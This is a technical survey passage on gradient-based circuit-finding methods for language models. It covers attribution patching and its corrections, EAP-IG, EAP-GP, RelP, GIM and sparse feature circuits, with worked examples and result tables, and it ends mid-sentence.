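Nanda compared the two methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for the outputs of attention heads and most layers, and for the query, key and value vectors within heads. A head compares queries with keys to compute its attention weights, then uses those weights to average the values. The estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer.

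One reason is that replacing the whole residual stream is a large change, and a straight-line estimate works best for small ones. Another is layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the next component reads it. In a simplified example, the stream has only two numbers and normalisation divides it by its length. A corrupted stream of (10, 0) becomes (1, 0), and a clean stream of (0, 10) becomes (0, 1), so the patch lowers the first normalised number from 1 to 0. But making (10, 0) slightly longer or shorter does not change the normalised vector, so the gradient with respect to the first number is zero, and the estimate leaves the first normalised number at 1.

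Nanda suggested using a stop-gradient, which treats the length as a constant when computing the gradient. In this example, dividing the differences of −10 and +10 by 10 gives the correct changes of −1 and +1. The answer is exact only because the two vectors have the same length. Kramár and colleagues thought this variant would probably improve the estimates for the residual stream, but left testing this to future work.

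A linear estimate also ignores effects that need two activations to change together. Activation patching has the same weakness when it replaces one activation at a time, and Nanda argued that attribution patching mostly fails where activation patching also fails. The unit in the table is an exception, since activation patching gives the right answer for it.

The quality of the estimates also varies between models. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In one of them, π0.5, the correlation between the two sets of effects was only 0.089, which is not statistically significant. For one kind of change to the instructions, attribution patching predicted the largest positive effect, but the true effect was negative.

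### From components to connections

A circuit includes which heads pass information to which, so a list of important heads is not enough to describe one. Researchers can patch a single connection, or edge, by changing what one component receives from another and leaving its other inputs unchanged. The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components, so testing every edge exactly takes a lot of compute even in a small model.

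Automatic Circuit Discovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, nevertheless relies on exact tests. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, the algorithm starts at the model's output and works backwards, patching one edge at a time and recording the change in the metric. If the change is smaller than a chosen threshold, the algorithm deletes the edge. Otherwise it keeps the edge and tests the edges that lead into it. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit.

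One test case was the Greater-Than task, in which GPT-2 small has to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1743 to the year 17" with a number above 43. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges and recovered all five component types in the circuit researchers had already found by hand.

Conmy then helped to develop a much faster competitor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored every edge with a gradient, averaged the absolute scores over many pairs of prompts, and kept the edges with the highest scores. They called this edge attribution patching. For an edge from an early component to a later one, the formula, which Nanda had already proposed, is

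score = (change in the early component's output) × (gradient at the later component's input)

The method again sums the products over all the numbers in the vector. A component's input is the sum of everything that earlier components have added to the residual stream, so every edge into that component uses the same gradient, and one backward pass is still enough. In a later test by Zhang and Wang, scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 on 100 examples took 1.6 seconds on one graphics processor.

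Syed and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks whose circuits researchers had worked out by hand: indirect-object identification, Greater-Than, and completing the documentation of a Python function. Edge attribution patching recovered the known edges best on two tasks, and a version of ACDC did best on the third.

This result was surprising for an approximation, especially a poor one. On the Python task, the gradient scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact effects, and the line of best fit suggested they were about twice as large as they should be. Some of the worst errors were on edges from the token embeddings. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved an embedding from its clean to its corrupted value, the metric changed quickly at first and then more slowly, but the estimate extrapolated from the initial rate.

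According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the method succeeds because the order of the scores matters more than their size. Doubling every score, for example, leaves the top 100 edges unchanged. The comparison also tests more than the use of gradients, because ACDC deletes edges as it goes, while edge attribution patching scores them all in the intact model. The hand-made circuits are also an imperfect standard, as Syed and colleagues acknowledged.

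Edge attribution patching doesn't work with KL divergence, the metric that ACDC's inventors recommended, although ACDC does. KL divergence measures how much a patch changes the model's output probabilities. It is zero when nothing has changed and can never be negative, so it is at its minimum for the unpatched model. The gradient there is zero, which would give every edge a score of zero. Mozer and Smolensky had met a similar problem with the squared error. Syed and colleagues avoided it by using metrics such as the logit difference.

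They recommended running edge attribution patching first and then ACDC on the remaining edges. On the Python task, this combination worked better than edge attribution patching alone. Edge pruning, a later method, trains an adjustable switch for every edge. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that edge pruning found circuits in GPT-2 that were as faithful as those from the other two methods, with fewer than half as many edges. Edge pruning has also worked on a model with 13 billion parameters.

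### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues made the first systematic study of when attribution patching misses important components. They found two common causes and corrected for both in a version called AtP*.

The first is saturated attention. If only one key changes, the attention weight w on its position is an S-shaped function of a score s:

w = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ)

When s is 6, the weight is 0.998 and the curve is nearly flat, with a slope of 0.0025. Suppose a patch lowers s to −2. The weight falls to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, so the head almost stops attending to that position. But the drop estimated from the gradient is only 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02.

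AtP* fixes this by computing the step exactly. It calculates the attention weights that each patched query or key would produce, then multiplies the change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. It still approximates the rest of the network. Doing this for all queries and keys adds less computation than two forward passes.

The second cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, giving −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

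To prevent this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. It then adds up the absolute values of the estimates and divides by one less than the number of layers, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero. Suppose a network has ten layers and the indirect effect passes through only one later layer. Blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other eight still gives 0.01. The average is 1.08 / 9 = 0.12. It is not usually this close to the true effect, but it no longer makes the component look irrelevant.

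Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes used to check each candidate by activation patching. Plain attribution patching did better than all the alternatives they tried, such as patching random groups of components and comparing the results. AtP* improved on it, mostly through its correction for attention. Attribution patching was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated passages of text.

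Researchers who use AtP* can also set an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the size of any effect it has missed. They patch random subsets of the components below the top of its ranking, and compare the runs that patched a given component with the runs that did not.

The extra work is not always worthwhile, because cancellation depends on the exact prompt and averaging over many prompts removes much of the problem. For averages, Kramár and colleagues recommended only the attention correction for queries and keys, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They were less confident about whole layers, for which they suggested ordinary activation patching. They tested only whether the methods rank components correctly, not whether the estimated effects have the right size.

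### Adding the curvature

The size of the errors was the subject of Zhang and Wang's work in June 2026. They started from the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for curvature. For a single activation,

M(a + d) − M(a) = d × M′(a) + ½ d² × M″(a) + remainder

If M = a² and a patch changes a from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, so attribution patching estimates the effect as 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order correction is ½ × 2² × 2 = 4. Adding it gives exactly 8, though for most functions some error remains after the correction.

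The correction has the same form as the score for weights in *Optimal Brain Damage*. For a vector, it is ½ dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. An activation with 1,000 numbers has a Hessian with a million entries, but a program can compute Hd without building H. It multiplies the gradient by d, adds up the products, and runs a second backward pass on the sum, which gives Hd. On the models Zhang and Wang timed, the corrected method took just under three times as long as plain attribution patching.

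The same calculation gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang define a reliability score as the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate:

R = |½ dᵀHd| / |d · ∇M|

For M = a², this is 4 / 4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. Despite its name, a high reliability score means that the estimate is unreliable. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the components whose estimates were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

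Activation patching ranked one head in the known indirect-object circuit 7th in GPT-2 small, but attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

Zhang and Wang also split the patch into several smaller steps, computing a new gradient and a new correction at each one. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects:

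| Model and task | Uncorrected | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual completion | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual completion | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% |

On Pythia-410M, a single correction more than doubled the error. This can happen when a patch is so large that the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the curvature further along. For example, let M be the natural logarithm of 1 + a, and let a change from 0 to 3. The true effect is 1.39. The gradient gives 3 and the correction is −4.5, so the corrected estimate is −1.5, which is further off and has the wrong sign. With three steps of 1, the corrected estimates are 0.50, 0.38 and 0.28, and their sum, 1.15, is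 much closer to the true effect.

Smaller steps also help with the unit that switches on at 2. At h = 1, its gradient and second derivative are both zero, so a single correction leaves the estimate at 0. With five steps of 0.6, the first two gradients are 0 and the other three are 3. The estimate is 3 × 3 × 0.6 = 5.4, compared with a true effect of 6.

The gains were smaller for factual completion, where five steps removed less than a quarter of the error for every model Zhang and Wang tested. More steps may not help. They also applied integrated gradients to one head at a time, which should converge on the exact effect of a patch as the number of steps grows. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, the error of this method was 17.26% with 10 steps and 18.47% with 35. An error from curvature should shrink with more steps, so the difference between the estimates and the patching results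 there probably has another cause.

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from the network's later response to a patch rather than from the nonlinear function at the patched component. They found that curvature through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on local curvature alone made the estimates far worse.

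Their figures for MLP neurons seem to point partly the other way. Attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% when they patched neurons in Pythia-410M before the nonlinear function, but 4.3% when they patched them after it. The later layers are the same in both cases, so the local function must account for much of the difference. Kramár and colleagues had scored neurons after the nonlinear function for this reason. A researcher who does the same has little need for the correction, which lowered the error only from 4.3% to 4.0%.

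The comparison with AtP* is also uncertain. On attention heads in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang reported errors of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for their own method. But they had to rebuild AtP* from its published description. They describe its second fix as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas Kramár and colleagues block one layer at a time for every component.

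### Correcting many estimates with a few patches

A researcher who checks an estimate by activation patching learns both the component's true effect and the estimate's error. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) introduced Guided-AP, a method that uses these errors to improve the unchecked estimates.

On a single prompt, many components have errors with the same sign. Guided-AP therefore patches a small sample of components with high, medium and low estimates, and takes the median error. It adds this median to every estimate it hasn't checked, and uses its remaining patches on the components with the largest estimates. Suppose the errors in the sample are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 5. The median is 0.3, so an unchecked estimate of 1.0 becomes 1.3. The error of 5 raises the mean to 1.24, and adding the mean instead would have given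 2.24. In the experiments, the median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

The obvious alternative is to use all the computing time to check the largest estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang compared the two approaches on Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Guided-AP measured 256 of them. For the same computing time, its average error was lower than the alternative's by 17% on the indirect-object task, 20% on subject-verb agreement and 26% on factual completion. On Qwen3-32B, the reductions were between 14% and 18%.

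The sample has to be representative. When the researchers checked only the largest estimates and applied the median error of those estimates to the rest, the average error rose in eight of the nine combinations. It almost doubled on the indirect-object task in Gemma.

The estimates were already good before these improvements. After the correction, the total error in Gemma was about 1% of the total effect, and both approaches found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. Guided-AP mainly helps someone who needs accurate values for thousands of neurons. On the indirect-object task, Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the error below 1%, while checking alone took 16.4 seconds. Checking alone was faster on subject-verb agreement, where it reached the same target in 0.4 seconds, compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP.

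Attribution patching also tends to repeat its errors across prompts, so if it underestimates a head's effect on one factual question, it will often do so on others. In a second experiment, on attention heads, the researchers measured the errors on one set of prompts and used them to correct each head's average effect on new prompts, without making exact measurements on the new prompts. For factual completion, this cut the error in the averages by 75% in one model and 79% in another, compared with uncorrected attribution patching. The second-order correction had helped least on factual completion, although the two studies used different models and error measures.

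The same procedure raised the error by 52% for Qwen2.5-7B on the indirect-object task. The researchers suspect that their sample of errors was biased because they had mostly measured heads with large estimates. Even where the correction helps, the initial measurements are projected to be worth the computing time only after 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, checking the largest estimates by activation patching is a better use of that time.

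## Integrated gradients and relevance propagation inside language models

Attribution patching is inaccurate when the gradient at the starting point differs greatly from the gradient further along. Researchers who scored pixels already had two remedies for this problem years earlier. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) replaces it with a fixed rule for distributing relevance. In 2024 and 2025, researchers applied both methods to the internal activations of language models, citing the older work as their source.

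### The average slope of one unit

In the one-unit example from the discussion of attribution patching, the metric is 3 × max(0, h − 2) and a patch raises h from 1 to 4. Attribution patching estimated no effect because the slope at h = 1 is 0. Over the whole change, the slope is 0 for the first third, until h reaches 2, and 3 for the other two thirds, so it averages 2. Multiplying this average by the change in h gives 2 × 3 = 6, the exact effect.

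As with knowledge neurons, integrating for one component at a time gives the same result as an ordinary patch but takes longer. Path integration saves time only if many components share one path. Zhang and Wang calculated that integrating separately for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B, at ten steps per head, takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one graphics processor for a whole task. Patching every head directly would take 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

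### EAP-IG: one path for every edge

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, found such a shared path. They noticed that edge attribution patching, the method that Syed and colleagues had tested against exact patching, uses essentially the same formula as gradient times input with a baseline. Integrated gradients had already improved on that formula for inputs, so they made the same change for edges and called the result EAP-IG. It works in three steps:

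1. Convert the clean and corrupted prompts into token vectors, z and z′, and mix them in several proportions. With five steps, the first mixture is one fifth clean and the last is entirely clean.
2. Run the model on each mixture and compute the gradient at the input of every component.
3. For an edge from component u to component v, average the gradients at v's input and multiply by the change in u's output.

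As a formula, with m steps and a loss L that is the metric with its sign reversed,

score(u, v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) × (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂zᵥ, computed at the mixture z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)

The path runs between the two prompts, and the network computes its internal activations from each mixture of the two. The same m runs can therefore be used to score every edge in the network, but the scores are no longer exact.

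Suppose the activation h in the one-unit example rises from 1 to 2 over the first three quarters of the path, then from 2 to 4 in the last quarter. The slope averages 3 × ¼ = 0.75, so the estimate is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 instead of 6. Conductance multiplies each slope by the change in h at that point, which gives the correct value of 6. In a real network, all the other activations also change along the path, so an EAP-IG score partly reflects their changes.

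Descriptions of EAP-IG differ on the path. Zhang and Wang write that it moves all the internal activations from clean to corrupted at once. Hanna and colleagues found that version in Miller and colleagues' software, and it did worse than their own on five of six tasks. They also tried a version that Marks and colleagues had developed for learned internal features, which moves the activations of one sublayer at a time. It worked about as well as their own, but the computation it requires grows with the depth of the model.

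### Few steps, better circuits and no clear gain in accuracy

Hanna and colleagues used five integration steps, which makes EAP-IG about five times as slow as edge attribution patching. Three steps seemed to be enough, although integrated gradients usually need 20 to 300 when applied to inputs. They suggest this may be because a clean and a corrupted prompt are closer together than a photograph and a black image, or because finding circuits doesn't require an accurate integral.

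Nanda suggested an even simpler method, which averages only the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. In the one-unit example, this gives a slope of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5 and an estimate of 4.5. EAP-IG beat this method on only one of the six tasks, so most of the benefit may come from using the gradients at both ends of the path rather than at the points in between.

Unlike edge attribution patching, EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, because that metric's gradient is zero on the clean prompt but not on the mixtures.

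The clearest improvement came on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to continue phrases such as "The keys on the cabinet" with a plural verb. Edge attribution patching scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. Without that edge, many of the selected heads had no input from within the circuit, so the procedure deleted them, which left circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP-IG kept the edge and found a faithful circuit, one that preserves the model's behaviour when everything outside it receives corrupted activations. On the indirect-object task with the logit difference, however, both gradient methods levelled off at about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits chosen by activation patching soon passed 80%.

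Hanna and colleagues found little evidence that EAP-IG estimates the effect of each patch more accurately than edge attribution patching, which would be a reason to expect better circuits from it. Its errors were not consistently smaller, and the differences between the two methods were small compared with the errors themselves. Its scores had a higher linear correlation with the exact effects, above 0.8 on every task, but its full ranking of the edges was further from the exact ranking. Its ranking was better among roughly the 50 most important edges, which matter most to a small circuit.

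EAP-IG has become a common choice for finding circuits. For example, *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, a 2026 paper on editing what a model knows, uses it to find the circuit to edit. However, the circuits EAP-IG finds can vary with the prompts and settings.

### EAP-GP: a path that depends on the model

A straight path can spend much of its length where the gradient is close to zero. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, examined an edge in the indirect-object task and found that the gradient was nearly flat over the first and last fifths of the path. They replaced the straight line with a path that depends on the network. At each point, the method computes the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output with the corrupted activation. It then takes a step of fixed length in that direction:

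next point = current point − g / ‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the squared distance between the two outputs. The score is again the average gradient along the path times the full difference between the two activations.

The table compares circuits containing 2.5% of the edges in GPT-2 small. The percentages show how much of the model's performance each circuit kept.

| Method | Indirect object | Time | Greater-Than | Time |
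|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 12.6 s | 96.3% | 11.7 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 49.7 s | 97.6% | 44.3 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 232.5 s | 99.8% | 210.7 s |

The gain on the indirect-object task is large, but EAP-GP takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG and 18 times as long as edge attribution patching. Part of the extra time is spent constructing the path, which needs its own forward and backward passes. Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse.

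The reasoning behind EAP-GP is less convincing than its results. Flat stretches of the path count toward the true effect, so leaving them out can cause an error. In the one-unit example, if every sampled slope came from the steep part, the average would be 3 and the estimate would be 9 instead of 6. Steps of fixed length also may not end at the corrupted activation, although the formula multiplies by the whole distance to it. EAP-GP may choose edges well, but its better circuits are not evidence that it estimates the effect of a patch more accurately.

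### Relevance rules as stop-gradients

LRP gives up the true gradient altogether. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, kept the formula for attribution patching and changed one of its factors:

score = (change in activation) × (LRP coefficient)

LRP gives each activation a relevance score, and the coefficient is that score divided by the activation. Like attribution patching, relevance patching (RelP) takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Its origins are unusually clear because its co-authors include Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, and Rezaei Jafari and Eberle, who had both worked on LRP rules for earlier models.

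Most of these rules need only a stop-gradient, which changes the backward pass and leaves the forward pass as it is. The rules differ in what they hold constant:

| Part of the network | Held constant | Models tested with this rule |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | the number that divides the activations | all eight |
| Activation function | the factor that multiplies the input | all eight |
| Linear layer | nothing | all eight |
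| Attention | the attention weights | none |
| Multiplicative gate | half of the product | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |

Normalisation can make gradient-times-input scores cancel out. Suppose the residual stream is (3, 4), normalisation divides it by its length, 5, and the metric is the first normalised number, 0.6. Raising the first number also increases the length, so the true gradient is (0.128, −0.096). Gradient times input then gives relevance scores of 0.384 and −0.384, which add up to zero even though the output is 0.6. If the length is held constant, the gradient is (0.2, 0) and the scores are 0.6 and 0. Holding the length constant is the stop-gradient that Nanda had suggested for attribution patching.

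**Activation functions.** Many language models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. It multiplies its input x by Φ(x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The rule holds Φ(x) constant, so the coefficient is the output divided by the input. On a graph of the function, this is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point.

At x = −0.75, the curve is at its lowest point and the true slope is almost zero. If a patch raises x to 2, the output rises by 2.12, but the gradient predicts almost no change. The rule uses a coefficient of 0.23, which predicts a rise of 0.62. This is still much too small, but the neuron no longer looks irrelevant. For the opposite patch, from 2 to −0.75, the true change is −2.12, while the gradient predicts −2.98 and the rule predicts −2.69.

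The rule does not help when a ReLU is switched off. The ReLU's output is zero, so the coefficient is also zero, and RelP would miss the effect in the one-unit example, as attribution patching does.

The basic LRP rule for a linear layer is the same as gradient times input. Other versions of the rule reduce noise or favour positive contributions, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the basic one.

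The rule for attention holds the attention weights constant and passes relevance back only through the vectors they average. This keeps the total relevance unchanged, but it assigns no relevance to anything that affected where the head attended. On the indirect-object task, it would leave out the heads that direct the name movers to the right name. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues listed the rule but did not use it in their experiments. Attribution graphs also hold attention weights fixed.

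Some newer models use a gated MLP, which multiplies two vectors that it computes from the same input. The ordinary gradient counts the product once for each factor. The rule for gates therefore divides the gradient by two, as DeepLIFT gave half of x₁x₂ to each input in the function 3x₁ + x₁x₂.

### How closely RelP matches activation patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models with between 70 million and seven billion parameters. In each pair, the subject and the indirect object exchanged roles. They scored the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, then measured the correlation with the exact effects from activation patching. The table shows five of the models, with attribution patching first and RelP second in each cell:

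| Model | MLP outputs | Attention outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.195, 0.992 | 0.979, 0.962 | 0.753, 0.968 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.006, 0.956 | 0.461, 0.965 | 0.740, 0.853 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501, 0.948 | 0.879, 0.903 | 0.695, 0.874 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910, 0.952 | 0.942, 0.956 | 0.391, 0.769 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471, 0.622 | 0.395, 0.569 | 0.230, 0.549 |

For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 large, attribution patching was no better than noise, while RelP came close to the exact results. In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differs from the ordinary gradient only in its rules for normalisation and activation functions, so those two stop-gradients must account for the whole improvement. The experiment does not separate their effects.

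RelP's gains for attention outputs were mostly small, and it did slightly worse than attribution patching in GPT-2 small. The gains were small partly because attribution patching already had a correlation above 0.87 for attention outputs in six of the eight models. RelP also leaves the gradient through the attention weights unchanged. In Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP improved all three correlations, but none rose above 0.63.

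A high correlation also does not mean that the estimates are the right size. If every RelP score were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. The results are good evidence that RelP can find important layers and positions on this task, but researchers who need accurate values would also have to check the errors.

In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits of learned internal features that handle subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M. RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and RelP didn't need the extra passes. However, researchers who use RelP must choose suitable rules for each architecture, while integrated gradients work on any differentiable network without changes.

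### GIM: when attention compensates for a change

Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, began with a problem they call attention self-repair, which also affects activation patching. Suppose a head gives two positions attention weights of 0.5 each, and both carry the value 1. A third position has a weight close to zero and carries the value 0. The head's output is 1. If a researcher removes the attention score for the first position, the softmax moves its weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the researcher removes both scores.

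The gradient vanishes for the same reason. If sⱼ is the weight on position j and gⱼ is the rate at which the output rises with that weight, the slope with respect to the score aⱼ is

∂z/∂aⱼ = sⱼ × Σₖ sₖ (gⱼ − gₖ)

When the positions with large weights have equal values of g, the differences between them are zero. The remaining terms contain the small weights, so they are close to zero. Kramár and colleagues corrected for a different kind of saturation, which arises when one position has nearly all the weight. Their correction computes the exact weights after a single change, but when the positions with large weights have equal values of g, a single change actually has no effect.

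Gradient interaction modifications (GIM) instead estimate what would happen if several scores changed together. The method recomputes the attention weights in the backward pass with a temperature of 2, which makes them more even. Suppose the weights are in the ratio 100 : 100 : 1 and the values of g are 1, 1 and 0. The slope for the first score is 0.498 × 0.005 = 0.0025. A temperature of 2 replaces each number in the ratio with its square root, giving 10 : 10 : 1. The formula then gives 0.476 × 0.048 = 0.023, about nine times as much. Edin and colleagues found this technique by experiment and chose the temperature using one model and two datasets.

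GIM also holds the divisor in normalisation constant and halves the gradient at products, both of which come from earlier work on LRP. Edin and colleagues show why halving helps when both factors depend on the same input. For example, if X = 3, the query 4X is 12, the key 5X is 15, and their product is 180. Setting X to zero reduces the product by 180, but multiplying X by the gradient gives an estimate of 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, which halving corrects to 180.

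On the MIB benchmark, GIM had the best average score for finding circuits, 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching. A method whose circuits matched the full model at every size would score 1. Scores above 1 come from circuits that outperform the full model, usually because they leave out components that work against the right answer. On a second measure, which rewards closeness to the full model and ignores the signs of the attribution scores, GIM did about as well as EAP-IG. GIM's main advantage therefore seems to be telling helpful components from harmful ones.

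GIM's borrowed rules, constant normalisation and halving, may contribute more than its new one, the temperature change. Edin and colleagues also used GIM to score input tokens, and left out one rule at a time. On yes-or-no questions in Gemma 2 2B, they measured how far the output fell as they removed the highest-scoring tokens, where a larger fall is better. The result was 0.59 for the full method, 0.53 without the temperature change, 0.37 without constant normalisation and 0.09 without halving. They did not repeat this test for circuits, where the rules' relative contributions could differ.

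### Why GIM does worse on single components

Zhang and Wang compared GIM with attribution patching for estimating the effect of patching one attention head. On 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, GIM was significantly worse. For the five most important heads on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, its average error was 54.7%, compared with 18.1% for attribution patching. The exception was Greater-Than in the same model, where GIM reduced the error from 44.1% to 41.4%.

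This does not contradict the MIB results. In the example of two positions with the same value, the exact effect of removing one score is zero. GIM is designed to give a larger number, which counts as an error in a comparison with single patches. But a test of a whole circuit replaces everything outside it at once. If both positions are outside, the output changes, so a method that scored them both near zero would leave out something the circuit needed. Edin and colleagues accept that the right estimate depends on whether the intervention would change several attention scores or one. GIM is always calculated as if the intervention would change all of them.

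Zhang and Wang describe only the softmax change in their version of GIM, so they may not have tested the other two modifications. In their smaller comparison on Pythia-410M, GIM had a lower error than attribution patching on attention heads (2.6% against 4.4%).

### What a rule gains and loses by leaving the gradient

The gradient accurately predicts the effect of very small changes, but a patch is often a large change. A rule that gives the wrong slope at the starting point can therefore still predict the patch's effect better than the gradient does. The rule for GELU replaces the slope at one point with the slope of the line from the origin to that point, which covers a longer distance. Treating the normalisation factor as fixed removes a response that may be strong at the starting point but changes along the patch.

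These rules also discard real effects. If a patch doubles the stream from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the normalised vector does not change. The gradient correctly predicts no effect, while the rule that holds the length constant predicts that the first normalised number will rise by 0.6. Halving is also wrong if a patch changes only the query. With the key fixed at 15, lowering the query from 12 to 0 reduces their product by 180, as the gradient predicts, but the halved estimate is 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for components that affect one factor more than the other.

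Smaller steps do not remove these errors. Averaging the true gradient along the path from (3, 4) to (6, 8) gives the exact effect, which is zero. The constant-length rule gives 0.6 with one step and approaches 0.42 as the number of steps grows. The second-order correction also has no clear meaning under this rule, because it is the next term in an expansion that begins with the true gradient.

The scores can also depend on the formula's notation. For x², the halving rule gives a slope of x if the program computes x times x, but the ordinary gradient gives 2x if the program computes a power. This breaks the axiom of Sundararajan and colleagues that networks with identical outputs should receive identical scores. Researchers who study internal mechanisms may want scores to reflect the network's structure, but here only the notation differs.

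Modifying the gradient is not mathematically guaranteed to improve it, so each rule needs testing against real interventions. Guided BackProp also modified the gradient, and its maps stayed the same when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network's weights. RelP has much better support, but its comparison with activation patching covers only the indirect-object task.

Zhang and Wang left RelP out of their comparison because it works at a "different granularity". Rezaei Jafari and colleagues scored the outputs of whole attention layers, while Zhang and Wang mostly scored single heads. The RelP formula also applies to single heads, so it could be compared directly with the second-order correction. This comparison would be especially useful for attention, where the correction worked well on several tasks and RelP gained least.

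## Scoring learned features and drawing attribution graphs

Attribution patching and its relatives can identify a neuron or an attention head that matters for an answer, but the score does not show what that component does. This was not a problem when scoring pixels or words, which people can interpret by looking at them. Around 2024, researchers began to score internal features found by an auxiliary network, hoping that these features would be as easy to read as words. They also scored the connections between features, which gave them a graph of steps from the prompt to the answer instead of a list of scores.

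### Three concepts in two neurons

Neurons would be the simplest units to use, since every network already has them. But many seem to respond to unrelated things, like the neuron in *Zoom In* that fired for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The first results from language models looked even worse. Cammarata describes two from 2023 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a small model Anthropic studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

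The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts like this:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

All three concepts change the first neuron's activation, so the inputs that affect it seem unrelated. But if the concepts rarely occur together, the two neurons' activations are enough to tell which one is present.

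A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that tries to recover such directions. It computes a large number of units f from a layer's activations x, then rebuilds the activations from those units:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Vf + c

Training adjusts the matrices W and V and the constants b and c to make the reconstruction x̂ accurate, with a penalty on active units so that only a few are active at once. For the example above, a perfect autoencoder would have three units, with the rows of the table as their weights. Given the activations (−1, 1.73), the units compute −1, 2 and −1, which ReLU turns into 0, 2 and 0. Only the unit for concept B is active, and multiplying B's row by 2 gives the original activations. In a trained autoencoder, the units are the learned features. Researchers still have to work out what each one stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

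A transcoder has the same structure as an autoencoder, but it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore imitates a computation, while an autoencoder only reconstructs activations at one point. This difference affects how connections are scored, because a path between two autoencoder features can run through an MLP's neurons and their nonlinear functions, but a transcoder replaces those neurons.

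### Sparse feature circuits

In 2024, Marks and colleagues combined sparse autoencoders with gradient-based attribution and called the results sparse feature circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) built on their software and benchmark. The benchmark tests subject-verb agreement with pairs of prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent". The metric is the logit of "are", the verb that fits the first prompt, minus the logit of "is".

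Let v be a learned feature's activation on the original prompt and v′ its activation on the altered one. The score is an integrated gradient between the two values, where m is the metric:

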